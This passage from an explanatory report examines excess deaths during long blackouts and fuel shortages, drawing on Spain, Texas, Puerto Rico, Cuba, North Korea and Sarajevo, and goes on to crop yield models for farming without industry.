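Over the whole week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, and its uncertainty range again included zero. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that the blackout shortened their lives by only a few days, which epidemiologists call mortality displacement. A longer period also includes more ordinary days, whose random variation can hide a short rise in deaths.

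Both studies found that most of the extra deaths in Spain were among women. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among those aged 85 and over.

The August 2003 blackout lasted about a day in New York City, and the city's health department attributed six deaths to it, mostly from carbon monoxide. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, modelled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 and estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but they were only 12 of the 90. Another 38 were from heart and circulatory disease, three from respiratory disease and 37 from other illnesses, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Mortality stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not only kill people who would have died within days anyway.

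In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid during record cold. *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, a Hobby School of Public Affairs survey of 1,500 residents, found that 69 per cent had lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half had lost running water.

The official death toll from the February 2021 winter storm in Texas rose from 151 that May to 246 in the final report. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the week of the storm, with a range of 426 to 978, after removing deaths from COVID-19. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on that analysis, later gave a preliminary estimate of 814, according to KUT (2022). The storm would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on, and the official toll includes 22 deaths in crashes on dangerous roads. But 158 people died of hypothermia, according to FOX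 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*, and many of them would probably have lived with heating.

*Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area, but Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a rise of about 11 per cent in deaths over the first three days of a typhoon blackout in Tokyo in 2019. Smaller New York outages between 2002 and 2014 coincided with rises in deaths of 2 to 6 per cent.

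### Nursing homes after Hurricane Irma and the Texas storm

Researchers can better separate the effects of a blackout from those of a storm by studying nursing homes, because the same storm cuts power to some homes and not others. When Hurricane Irma hit Florida in September 2017, the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home near Miami, lost its air conditioning. Twelve residents died, and a medical examiner ruled that heat was the main cause of many of the deaths.

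Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, compared 299 Florida nursing homes that lost power with 292 that did not. The homes had about 54,000 residents aged 65 or over in total. Residents of the homes that lost power had 25 per cent higher odds of dying in the first seven days and 12 per cent higher odds over 30 days.

Residents of the homes without power were slightly older, which could explain part of the difference. But the odds of death were also about 25 per cent higher among residents aged 85 or over. A bigger limitation is that most homes did not record how long the power was off, so the data cannot show how the risk grew from hour to hour. Florida now requires nursing homes to have backup power and enough fuel to run air conditioning for 96 hours.

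*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed about 45,000 long-stay residents in Texas. Deaths were falling in all the homes because of COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell less in homes that had lost power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week, when about half a per cent of residents normally died each week. In homes that lost both, the difference was 0.60 points, which would more than double the normal rate. In homes that lost only one, it was not significant.

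The estimate for homes that lost both is imprecise, ranging from 0.04 to 1.16 points. The analysis also excludes the week of the storm and the week after, so it misses any immediate deaths. Still, the result suggests that one failure makes another more dangerous. Staff can work by torchlight, but keeping frail people clean and free of infection is much harder in the dark without water.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

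Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Irma damaged the island's infrastructure. From then until the end of the year, the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without a mobile signal. Remote households went without these services for much longer than others, according to NLIHC's *Deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria Far Higher than Official*, a summary by a housing charity. Many still had no power when researchers interviewed them in January and February 2018.

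The official death toll was 64. Puerto Rico had not adopted the federal procedure for recording deaths that a disaster causes directly or indirectly, so the toll missed most people who died of illness in the following months.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) independently estimated the death rate from a survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households. The rate from the hurricane to the end of the year was 14.3 per 1,000 people a year, up from 8.8 in the same period of 2016. This implied 4,645 excess deaths, with a range of 793 to 8,498. At about three people per household, the sample would have contained only about 40 deaths, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate a great deal. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one remained in the household to report the death.

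Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, instead used Puerto Rico's death records to estimate 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018. The government adopted that number as its official toll. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the island's population, because many people had left for the US mainland and fewer deaths would be expected among those who remained. When the researchers ignored the departures, they estimated only about 1,200 excess deaths.

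Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, made a simpler comparison that shows the same effect. They counted 18,510 deaths between mid-September 2017 and the end of March 2018, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. By their figures, the island's population had fallen by about 100,000, to 3.26 million. At the previous year's death rate, a population of that size would have had about 16,330 deaths, so the excess was closer to 2,200.

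Some people who left Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria also died. The University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* describes excess deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland, especially those with less education. The researchers thought some older people with heart disease, cancer or diabetes might not have received the care they needed after arriving.

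Deaths continued long after the wind and floods. BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths in about the first six weeks, roughly a third of the 2,975 that Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found over six months. The two estimates used different methods, so the fraction is approximate. The table shows how deaths from particular causes changed, according to Cowan and colleagues.

| Cause of death | Mid-September 2016 to March 2017 | Mid-September 2017 to March 2018 | Change in death rate |
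|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 2,656 | 3,023 | +18% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,205 | 1,437 | +23% |
| Diabetes | 1,766 | 1,966 | +15% |
| Sepsis | 409 | 566 | +43% |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 864 | 985 | +18% |
| End-stage kidney disease | 490 | 556 | +17% |
| Suicide | 104 | 142 | +41% |
| Cancer | 2,883 | 2,757 | −1% |

Homicides in Puerto Rico rose from 382 to 416, and the 34 additional killings were about 2 per cent of the 1,650 extra deaths. These figures offer little support for the view that a long blackout would kill mainly through violence, though the island had police, troops and imported food throughout.

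Cowan and colleagues also mapped deaths from chronic diseases and sepsis by small area. Areas with many older people, apartment buildings or households without a car were more likely to have clusters of deaths, either only after the hurricane or both before and after it. Many apartment buildings in Puerto Rico house older people, so age may explain part of the link with apartments. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found that recovery varied with age and how developed a municipality was. Poor and elderly people faced a higher risk of dying for the full six months, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months*.

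Residents did much of the early relief work themselves. Neighbours cleared fallen trees from roads, shared generators by running extension cords between houses, and collected water from mountain springs. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, people charged phones and used breathing equipment at Casa Pueblo, a community organisation that already had solar panels. Volunteers in Caguas and other towns opened mutual aid centres, where they cooked meals for local people. Some of the centres were still running years later.

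The death studies didn't measure mutual aid, so they can't show how many lives it saved. It could help most with meals, water and lighting. But many kidney patients depended on one of two dialysis locations that each treated 2,000 to 4,000 people, and a neighbour's generator could not replace those.

### What people die of

Delayed or interrupted medical care seems to be the biggest cause of death in a long outage. Families in the Puerto Rican survey blamed it for about a third of the deaths they reported. Patients miss dialysis, run out of medicine or can't reach an ambulance. Even in New York's one-day blackout, pharmacies closed, ambulances were slower and rescuers freed people from hundreds of lifts.

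People who rely on electrical medical equipment at home are at risk from the first hours of an outage. In New York, 7.6 per cent of households include someone who uses such equipment, for example an oxygen concentrator, and in some neighbourhoods nearly 17 per cent do. The neighbourhoods with the highest shares also tend to be poorer, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The department found that households with this equipment prepared for outages more often than others but felt no better prepared.

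Heat and cold kill mainly people who are already frail, and the risk depends on the season. Spain's mild weather may partly explain why deaths rose less there than in New York.

Carbon monoxide can kill healthy people of any age, usually when they try to stay warm or run a generator. Among Texans who stayed at home without power, 26 per cent used a gas oven or hob for heat and 8 per cent used a grill or smoker indoors. The Texas toll includes 19 carbon monoxide deaths. In Spain and Portugal, fumes and fires caused four of the eight confirmed deaths.

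Road crashes and falls also increase when lights fail, but most of the extra deaths in the large outages came from existing illness. Ordinary outages have a similar but smaller effect. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of over 23 million Americans aged 65 or more, found that emergency admissions for heart disease rose by about 4 per cent in the week after an outage of eight hours or longer.

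### Deaths per day without power

To compare outages of different lengths, the table divides excess deaths by the product of the number of people who lost power and the average time they were without it. The populations and times are approximate. For New York, the calculation assumes that everyone lost power for a full day.

| Outage | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Time without power | Excess deaths per million people per day without power |
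|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 10 hours | 9 (range 1 to 16) |
| New York, 2003 | 6 | 90 | 1 day | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 | 42 hours | 22 (range 13 to 30) |
| Puerto Rico, to the end of 2017 | 64 | 4,645 | 84 days | 17 (range 3 to 31) |

The Puerto Rican row uses the household survey because it counts deaths and days without power over the same months. Using the 2,975 deaths from the official records gives a figure of at most 11, because those deaths run to February 2018 while the count of days without power stops in December 2017. Florida is missing because the length of most outages there is unknown.

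The death rates are surprisingly close for outages that differ so much in length. But they all include deaths from the weather or the storm as well as from the power cut, and the ranges are so wide that the true rates could differ greatly.

### Why the rates do not apply to a whole year

If 9 to 22 people per million died every day for a year, 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of the population would die. In the United States that would be about 1 to 2.7 million people, compared with nearly 300 million in the forecast that 90 per cent would die. The calculation is useful for comparison but would be a poor forecast.

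The daily death rate could fall over time, because the frailest people would die early and survivors would learn safer ways to heat their homes and might move in with relatives. But each of these places kept receiving supplies from outside. Puerto Rico imports most of its food, and ships continued to bring it. The EMP Commission expected famine deaths to begin in the second or third month of a national blackout, and many Puerto Ricans were without power for that long without starving. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a country that cannot move its food. Cuba's shortages in the 1990s lasted for years, but the country still had some fuel and electricity.

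Medicine would also become a bigger problem. Hospitals in Puerto Rico could get drugs and generator fuel from the mainland, and patients could fly there for treatment. After a national or worldwide technological collapse, insulin factories would also stop. People with type 1 diabetes would die soon after the remaining stock ran out or spoiled, including many young people who would have survived every outage in the table.

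## Countries and cities that went years without fuel or power

The blackouts that epidemiologists have studied lasted a few months at most. Cuba and North Korea lost much of their fuel for years after Soviet support ended around 1990, and Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital, spent nearly four years under siege. In 2026 Cuba lost most of its imported oil again. All of these places kept some fuel and electricity, so they show how people live through a long shortage, which is milder than a technological collapse.

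### Cuba in the 1990s

The Soviet Union used to supply nearly all of Cuba's imported oil and paid high prices for its sugar. Peter Rosset and Medea Benjamin report in *The Greening of the Revolution* (1994) that between 1989 and 1992, Cuba's oil imports fell from 13 million tonnes to 6.1 million, fertiliser from 1.3 million tonnes to 300,000, and animal feed from 1.6 million tonnes to 475,000. This seriously threatened the food supply because more than half of the calories Cubans ate had come from abroad. At the worst point, power cuts lasted up to 16 hours a day.

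Cuba's government called the crisis the "Special Period in Time of Peace" and adapted plans it had made for a wartime blockade. Every household already had a ration book, and the state kept the system going with smaller rations. It imported more than a million bicycles from China to replace buses. Farmers trained oxen to pull ploughs, and the number of working oxen more than doubled. In the cities, people grew vegetables on vacant land, often in raised beds filled with compost. By the late 1990s Havana had more than 8,000 officially recognised gardens.

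Economic reforms also helped Cuba. In 1993 the government turned most state farms into cooperatives and let people hold US dollars, which made it easier for relatives abroad to send money. In 1994 it allowed farmers to sell their surplus at market prices. The government built up tourism as well, to earn foreign currency.

The gardens that admirers often credit with saving Cuba did improve people's diets, but vegetables contain few calories, and Cuba went on importing much of its grain. Julia Wright, a British researcher who studied Cuban farms about a decade after the crisis began, found that many farmers would have gone back to chemical fertilisers if they could have got them.

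Cubans still went hungry. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2007) estimated in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that the average diet fell from 2,899 to 1,863 kilocalories a day. The second figure may be too low, since official figures easily miss food that people grew themselves or bought illegally. Adults in the city of Cienfuegos lost about 5.5 kilograms on average. More than 50,000 Cubans developed a nerve disease that damaged their sight or the feeling in their limbs, mainly because they lacked B vitamins. Cases fell after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population in 1993.

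Old Cubans suffered most. Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana reported in 1997 that the death rate among Cubans over 65 rose from 48.4 per 1,000 in 1989 to 55.7 in 1993. Cuba had about a million people that age, so the increase amounted to roughly 7,000 extra deaths a year at the peak, though some of it may reflect an older population. Infant mortality kept falling, probably because the state gave mothers and babies priority for food and medical care. Franco and colleagues found that deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell in the years after the crisis, which they linked to lower weight and more exercise.

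### The North Korean famine

North Korea lost a similar share of its oil. South Korea's central bank estimated that its crude oil imports fell from 18.5 million barrels in 1990 to 6.9 million in 1996. The Soviet Union had begun to demand payment in hard currency, and by 1993 imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s level. China made up part of the loss but cut its grain exports in 1994, after a poor harvest at home.

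Mountains cover most of the country, so farmers had to get high yields from little land. They relied on electric irrigation pumps and on fertiliser from factories that needed coal and electricity. When fuel and spare parts ran short, mines produced less coal, power stations generated less electricity and the factories made less fertiliser. Fertiliser use fell by well over half, although there are no reliable annual figures.

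About three in five North Koreans depended on state rations. In 1991 the government was urging people to eat only two meals a day, and by 1994 ration deliveries had largely stopped in parts of the industrial north-east. Severe floods in August 1995 destroyed crops, grain stores and coal mines, and the government asked for international aid.

For a 1999 study in *The Lancet*, Courtland Robinson and colleagues interviewed 440 North Koreans, mostly from the north-east, who had crossed into China. Their households' average grain ration had fallen from 150 grams per person a day in 1994 to 30 grams in 1997. By then only 6 per cent of the households lived mainly on rations, while 39 per cent lived mainly on wild food. The annual death rate in the households nearly doubled between 1995 and 1997, from 28.9 to 56 per 1,000.

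North Koreans survived by breaking rules. They farmed hillsides, sold their furniture, and stripped copper from idle factories to trade for Chinese grain. Women did much of the trading because men still had to report to workplaces that had no work for them. Illegal and half-legal markets gradually replaced rations for much of the population, but the government did not formally accept the markets until the early 2000s.

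Estimates of the death toll from North Korea's famine vary widely. The government gave a figure of 220,000 for 1995 to 1998. Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity, estimated around three million by applying refugees' accounts to the whole country, but most of the refugees came from the worst-hit region. In 2001, Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated 600,000 to one million deaths. In 2012, Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek estimated 240,000 to 420,000 by reconstructing the population from the 1993 and 2008 censuses. The last two estimates range from about 1 to 5 per cent of a population of about 21 million. Both depend on North Korean statistics, which outsiders cannot check.

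### Why Cuba avoided a famine

The table compares the two countries. Its figures are approximate.

| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Oil supply that remained | 47% (1992, compared with 1989) | 37% (1996, compared with 1990) |
| Farmland per person | 0.3 hectares | 0.1 hectares |
| Growing season | All year | Spring to autumn |
| Extra deaths | Thousands a year, mainly old people | 240,000 to one million in total |

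The bad weather that the North Korean government blamed for the famine cannot have started it, because rations had failed in the north-east before the first flood. But floods in 1995 and 1996 and a drought in 1997 certainly made the famine worse.

The loss of oil is not enough to explain the difference either, because Cuba lost almost as much. Land and climate are more convincing explanations. North Korea had about a third as much farmland per person as Cuba, and a lost crop could not be replaced until the following year. People also needed fuel to keep warm during the bitterly cold winters. But South Korea and Japan have even less farmland per person and avoid famine by importing food, which raises the question of why North Korea did not import more.

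Money was part of the reason. North Korea had defaulted on its foreign debts in the 1970s, so few lenders trusted it, and it had no equivalent of Cuba's tourists or Cuban emigrants in Florida. However, Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), calculated that imports worth $100 million to $200 million, about 1 to 2 per cent of national income, would have closed the food gap. They found that the government cut its commercial food imports as aid arrived, and so used the aid partly to save money.

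The government also favoured the army and the capital, Pyongyang, when distributing food. Andrew Natsios, a former aid official, argued in *The Great North Korean Famine* (2001) that the government deliberately cut off food supplies to the north-east. Outsiders have little evidence of what the leaders intended, but the difference between regions is well documented.

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines do not happen in working democracies, because voters and newspapers force governments to act. This may help explain why North Korea's leaders could let so many people die. But Cuba was also a one-party state with a censored press, so a lack of democracy cannot explain why the two countries fared so differently.

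In *Global Energy Crunch* (2010), the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs compared North Korea and Cuba as models of how societies might react to an oil shortage. He thought North Korea's elite had protected its privileges at the expense of everyone else, while Cubans coped through strong ties among neighbours and relatives. Cubans did share a great deal, but it is hard to know whether North Koreans were less willing to help or had much less to share.

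Most likely, the loss of fuel and fertiliser caused hunger in both countries, scarce land made North Korea more vulnerable, and its government's choices turned a shortage into a famine. A comparison of two countries cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Sarajevo under siege

Bosnian Serb forces surrounded Sarajevo in April 1992, and the siege formally ended in February 1996. About 350,000 people remained in the city. The besiegers controlled most of the lines and pipes that brought in power, gas and water, and could shut them off. Supplies sometimes returned for a few hours or days, then failed again. In autumn 1992, aid officials warned that cold and hunger could kill hundreds of thousands of people across Bosnia that winter.

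People made small stoves from tin cans and old washing machines. They cut down the trees in the parks, then burned furniture, shoes and books. Some tapped into gas pipes whenever there was any pressure, which caused explosions and fires. They collected water from springs, the river and the city's brewery, which had its own source. Queuing was dangerous, and in July 1993 a shell killed at least a dozen people waiting for water in the suburb of Dobrinja.

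In the summer of 1993, residents of Sarajevo had only about five litres of water each per day, according to American health officials who visited. Planners for Germany's emergency wells allow three times that amount per person. Cases of dysentery and hepatitis A rose sharply. Fred Cuny, an American relief engineer, had water filters flown in and installed them in a road tunnel, where shells could not reach them.

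Residents grew vegetables on balconies, in parks and beside apartment blocks, using seeds from relief agencies. This gave them fresh food when most aid came in tins and sacks. But they could not have grown enough to live on, and most of their food came from outside.

Between July 1992 and January 1996, aircraft made more than 12,000 flights to besieged Sarajevo and brought in about 160,000 tonnes of supplies, mostly food. That is about 360 grams per resident per day, or about 270 grams after subtracting the nearly one quarter of the aid that went to the Bosnian Serb side under the deal that opened the airport. If all of that were dry grain, it would provide around 900 kilocalories a day, less than half of what an adult needs. Much of the rest came from lorry convoys, smugglers and household stores. From the summer of 1993, people also brought in food, fuel and weapons through a tunnel under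 the airport, which later carried an electric cable.

Peter Andreas argued in *Blue Helmets and Black Markets* (2008) that the siege of Sarajevo lasted so long partly because it was never complete. Soldiers and criminals on both sides made money from trade across the front line, and some UN peacekeepers sold supplies too. People with money could buy food this way, and the rest relied on aid.

Adults in Sarajevo lost about 10 kilograms on average in the first year or so of the siege, but very few people starved. Counts of those killed in the siege range from about 11,500 to 14,000, nearly all by shells, bullets and other violence. The forecast mass deaths from cold and hunger didn't happen because aid got through, the first winter was fairly mild and people improvised. A city with the same stoves and gardens but no airlift would probably have starved.

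### Cuba's fuel cut-off in 2026

Cuba produces about 40 per cent of the 100,000 barrels of oil it needs each day. In 2025 Venezuela supplied 61 per cent of its oil and Mexico 25 per cent, according to ACAPS (2026), an organisation that analyses humanitarian crises. Venezuelan shipments stopped after the United States captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. On 29 January the US government issued an order to restrict oil supplies from other countries, and by the end of the month Mexico had also suspended shipments. Cuban authorities told the United Nations (2026) that no fuel imports had arrived since 13 December 2025.

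By 10 April daily power cuts lasted 12 to 20 hours, and some lasted two or three days. Light at night, measured by satellite, had fallen by 6 per cent in the year to February, then fell by about 35 per cent in March alone.

According to CiberCuba (2026), a Russian tanker docked on 31 March with 700,000 barrels of crude. Once refined, the oil gave Havana several days without blackouts, but the effect soon faded.

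The shortage continued for the rest of the year. At six in the morning on 2 November, power stations could supply only 970 of the 2,300 megawatts customers wanted, according to Cubadebate's *Situación del SEN para el 02 de noviembre de 2026* (2026), a report in the official press. On 6 December there were power cuts throughout the day and night, and the shortfall peaked at 1,666 megawatts at half past six in the evening. Cubadebate's *Para el horario de máxima demanda se estima un déficit de 1825* (2026) forecast a shortfall of 1,825 megawatts for the following evening. Solar parks without batteries cannot help much at that hour because the sun has already set.

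### How often the whole grid failed

Cuba has had daily power cuts, and its national grid has also collapsed completely several times. News organisations give different totals for the collapses, mainly because some include failures that affected only part of the island.

| Date in 2026 | Area that lost its grid connection | Running total of national collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Two-thirds of the country | 0 |
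| 16 March | Whole country | 1 |
| 21 March | Whole country | 2 |
| 14 May | Eastern provinces | 2 |
| 6 July | Whole country | 3 |
| 10 July | Whole country | 4 |
| 14 July | Whole country | 5 |
| 2–3 August | Whole country, twice in under 24 hours | 7 |
| 18 September | Whole country | 8 |
| 25 October | Two eastern provinces | 8 |

Translating Cuba's *Cuba's National Electrical System Collapses Completely* (2026) classed the 4 March failure as partial and the 16 March failure as the year's first total collapse. Associated Press' *Cuba's power grid collapses leaving it without electricity for the 3rd time* (2026) included the 4 March failure, making 21 March the third collapse that month. In May, ACAPS counted a total of at least four, which matches the table if ACAPS included both partial failures.

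From July, the counts of Cuba's grid collapses mostly agree. EFE's *Más de la mitad de Cuba ya está conectada al sistema eléctrico* (2026) called the collapse on 18 September the eighth of the year. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) called it "at least" the sixth since the fuel cut-off, which is consistent with EFE's count. The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) still gave a total of eight in mid-October, and the failure on 25 October cut off only Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo.

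Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) counted the collapse of Cuba's grid on 14 July as the eleventh since 2022. It was the fifth of 2026, so six must have happened from 2022 to 2025.

Engineers restart a collapsed grid one small area at a time, so they can choose whom to supply first. The morning after the grid collapsed on 21 March, about 72,000 customers in Havana had power again, including five hospitals, according to Fortune (2026).

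### Water, hospitals and food

Most of Cuba's 3,300 water pumping stations need power from the grid. According to UN News (2026), by early April about a million people depended on water from tanker lorries, which were short of diesel. In three provinces about 156,000 people relied on tankers that often came only once a month. In Matanzas people dug their own wells in residential areas, where sewage can easily contaminate the water.

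Cuba's hospitals got priority for electricity but still could not work normally. In *Cuba is Running Out of Time*, Francisco Pichón, the UN's coordinator in the country, pointed out that they also need water on the wards, food, and fuel for ambulances. ACAPS, citing the UN's plan for Cuba, reported that hospitals had failed to carry out nearly 96,400 operations between January and March, including about 11,200 on children. Power cuts disrupted treatment for 3,000 dialysis patients and about 28,000 people having chemotherapy or radiotherapy. About 30,000 children had missed vaccinations, though in May UN Geneva's *Blackouts and shortages disrupt healthcare across Cuba* (2026) reported that routine vaccination was continuing under strain.

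The UN probably got many of these numbers from the Cuban government, which has an interest in showing the damage done by US policy. The numbers measure missed treatment, and ACAPS gave no estimate of excess deaths. Nobody can yet say whether the crisis has killed more people than the one in the 1990s.

Cuba imports more than 90 per cent of its cereals. Without fuel, ports worked slowly and lorries could not move food to the cities before it spoiled. The fuel shortage also came during the planting season for maize and rice, and 72 per cent of irrigated land depends on electric or diesel pumps.

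Many of these problems began before the fuel cut-off, as the table shows.

| | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall in electricity on a December day | 2,184 megawatts (23 December 2025) | 1,666 megawatts (6 December) |
| People without safe water | 39% (2025) | 33% (spring) |
| Food production | Fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025 | Poor maize and rice harvests expected |
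| Protests | About 24 a month (July 2024 to June 2025) | 100 in March |

Cuba's electricity shortfall on 23 December 2025 was close to the record, according to CiberCuba's *Christmas in the Dark in Cuba* (2025). By then Cuba had gone ten days without a recorded fuel import, but people in some areas were already protesting on 8 December about power cuts of more than 12 hours, according to elTOQUE's *Cuba on the Brink* (2025). A smaller shortfall a year later does not prove that people had more electricity, because the shortfall is the gap between supply and demand, and demand falls when businesses close and people emigrate.

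The two water figures show that a third or more of Cubans lacked safe water before the oil stopped. They come from different sources and may not measure the same thing, so they don't show that access improved. Health had also been getting worse, with official infant mortality rising from 4 per 1,000 births in 2018 to 7.1 in 2024. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa damaged clinics and water systems in the east, and by December workers had repaired only 36 per cent of the damaged health facilities.

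The evidence that the cut-off itself did harm is strongest for things that changed suddenly in early 2026, such as transport, rubbish collection, cancelled surgery and light at night. The journalist Andrea Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* that public transport was still largely stopped in July.

### How Cubans coped and protested in 2026

Cuban families cooked when the power came on. A 62-year-old woman in Havana told AFP that she woke to find the electricity back and cooked some beans, but then it failed again (CTV News' *Cuba faces third nationwide blackout in less than 10 days* (2026)). When there was neither power nor bottled gas, many people cooked with charcoal or firewood. Some charged batteries from solar panels they set up in the street. The UN planned to install panels at hospitals, schools and irrigation systems.

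Cubans who received money from relatives abroad could get solar panels and buy food most easily. About 300,000 old people in Cuba live alone, and many depend on rations and small state pensions. In September, the Associated Press article *The psychological toll of Cuba's multiple crises is pushing many islanders* (2026) reported that daily life was bringing many Cubans close to breaking point.

Most protests were peaceful, and people often banged pots during blackouts to show their anger. On 14 March, however, protesters in the town of Morón set fire to the local Communist Party office, and in May residents of Havana built a barricade. Police detained some protesters, and the state kept control. Crowds mainly demanded electricity and food from the government, whereas people looted during Venezuela's 2019 blackout.

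### How much partial supplies and outside aid mattered

A small supply of fuel or power can save many lives if it goes to the right places. A hospital, a bakery or a water pump uses far less power than a city. Engineers in Cuba reconnected hospitals first, and the Sarajevo bakery kept making bread with flour and fuel from the UN. These cases suggest that a few working power stations could greatly reduce deaths in a long blackout, if somebody can decide where the power goes and get it there.

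Outside aid did not prevent many deaths in North Korea. The country still had more than a third of its earlier oil supply, and from 1995 an international group led by the United States sent it heavy fuel oil under a nuclear agreement. Food aid eventually fed about a third of the population, but much of it arrived after many people had died, and the government did not send enough food to the worst-hit areas. In a 1998 survey, 62 per cent of young children were too short for their age because of long-term malnutrition.

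Outside food was essential in every case. Cuba never stopped importing grain, and Sarajevo could not have lasted a winter without the airlift. The gardens, oxen and markets helped, but they added to supplies from factories and farms that still had power. People also used goods made in industrial countries, including bicycles, vitamin tablets, water filters and solar panels.

Emigration left fewer people to share the remaining supplies. About 35,000 Cubans left by raft in the summer of 1994, after a protest in Havana. Since 2021 Cuba's population may have fallen by 18 per cent or more as people moved abroad, though many of those who left were skilled workers such as doctors. North Koreans who tried to leave had to cross a guarded border illegally, and China often sent them back.

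Aid also needs fuel to reach people. In March 2026, dozens of containers of relief for survivors of Hurricane Melissa sat in storage in Cuba because there was too little fuel to take them east.

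## Could enough food and water be supplied without industry?

Cuba, North Korea and Sarajevo all received food from places whose farms and factories still worked. After a worldwide technological collapse, which food researchers call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, no such places would exist. People would have to live on stored food and on whatever farmers could grow without factories. No modern population has tried this, so most of the evidence comes from models.

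Many of these models come from researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity co-founded by the engineer David Denkenberger. He co-wrote both the pessimistic and the optimistic studies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

### What industry gives a farm

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form. Factories combine it with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, at high temperature and pressure to make ammonia, which plants can use once it is in the soil. Without these factories, farmers would depend on manure, human waste and legumes such as beans and peas, whose roots house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air.

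Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *Nature Geoscience* in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed about 48 per cent of humanity. The geographer Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at about 40 per cent. Both figures reflect present diets, and people could eat much of the grain that now goes to animals, so neither is a forecast of how many would starve.

Farmers also need diesel for tractors and harvesters, and power for irrigation pumps. Irrigated land is about a fifth of the world's cultivated area but grows about 40 per cent of its food. Pesticides limit the damage from insects, weeds and fungi. Seed companies sell varieties that yield heavily with plenty of fertiliser, and many farmers in rich countries buy new seed every year.

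### How far harvests would fall

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen without industry to wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and collected data for each cell on yield in about 2010, nitrogen from fertiliser and manure, pesticides, the share of land under irrigation, climate and soil. They had no world map of tractors, so they inferred machine use from a map of ploughing methods.

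They used 80 per cent of the cells to estimate how yields varied with these factors, and the other 20 per cent to check the result. Their equation for each crop has the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures how strongly yield varies with it. Because the equation uses a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation costs a crop 40 per cent of its yield and losing machinery costs 20 per cent, losing both leaves 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent. The real combined effect could be larger or smaller. Fertiliser does little for a crop that is dying of drought, for example, so a farmer who has already lost the water may lose less by losing the fertiliser too.

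The researchers then changed the inputs to match a collapse. In the first year, farmers can still run their machines, because the world holds about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Powered irrigation stops at once. Leftover fertiliser equals about 12 per cent of normal use, and the researchers assumed that pesticides would be about as scarce. From the second year, farmers have no synthetic fertiliser, pesticides or powered machines. Their only added nitrogen comes from the manure of the cattle that pull their ploughs. With one animal for every five hectares, the manure supplies about eight kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year.

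| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Yields would fall most where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of their yields, while the average loss in Africa would be about 26 per cent, because many African farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

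These estimates are probably too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked suitable global data on seed, crop varieties, farmers' skills, tools and feed for working animals, so they left these out. They expected that including most of them would increase the estimated losses. Maize would be especially vulnerable, since most of it grows from hybrid seed. The equation also overestimates yields on the poorest farmland, which makes subsistence regions look safer than they may be.

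The rice result is the least reliable. According to the equation, rice would yield over 10 per cent more without pesticides. This surprised the researchers, who suspected poor data. The error probably makes the estimated loss too small. The paper also gives two figures, 45 and 18 per cent, for the effect of nitrogen on rice. Rice is a staple for much of Asia, so a mistake here could affect very many people.

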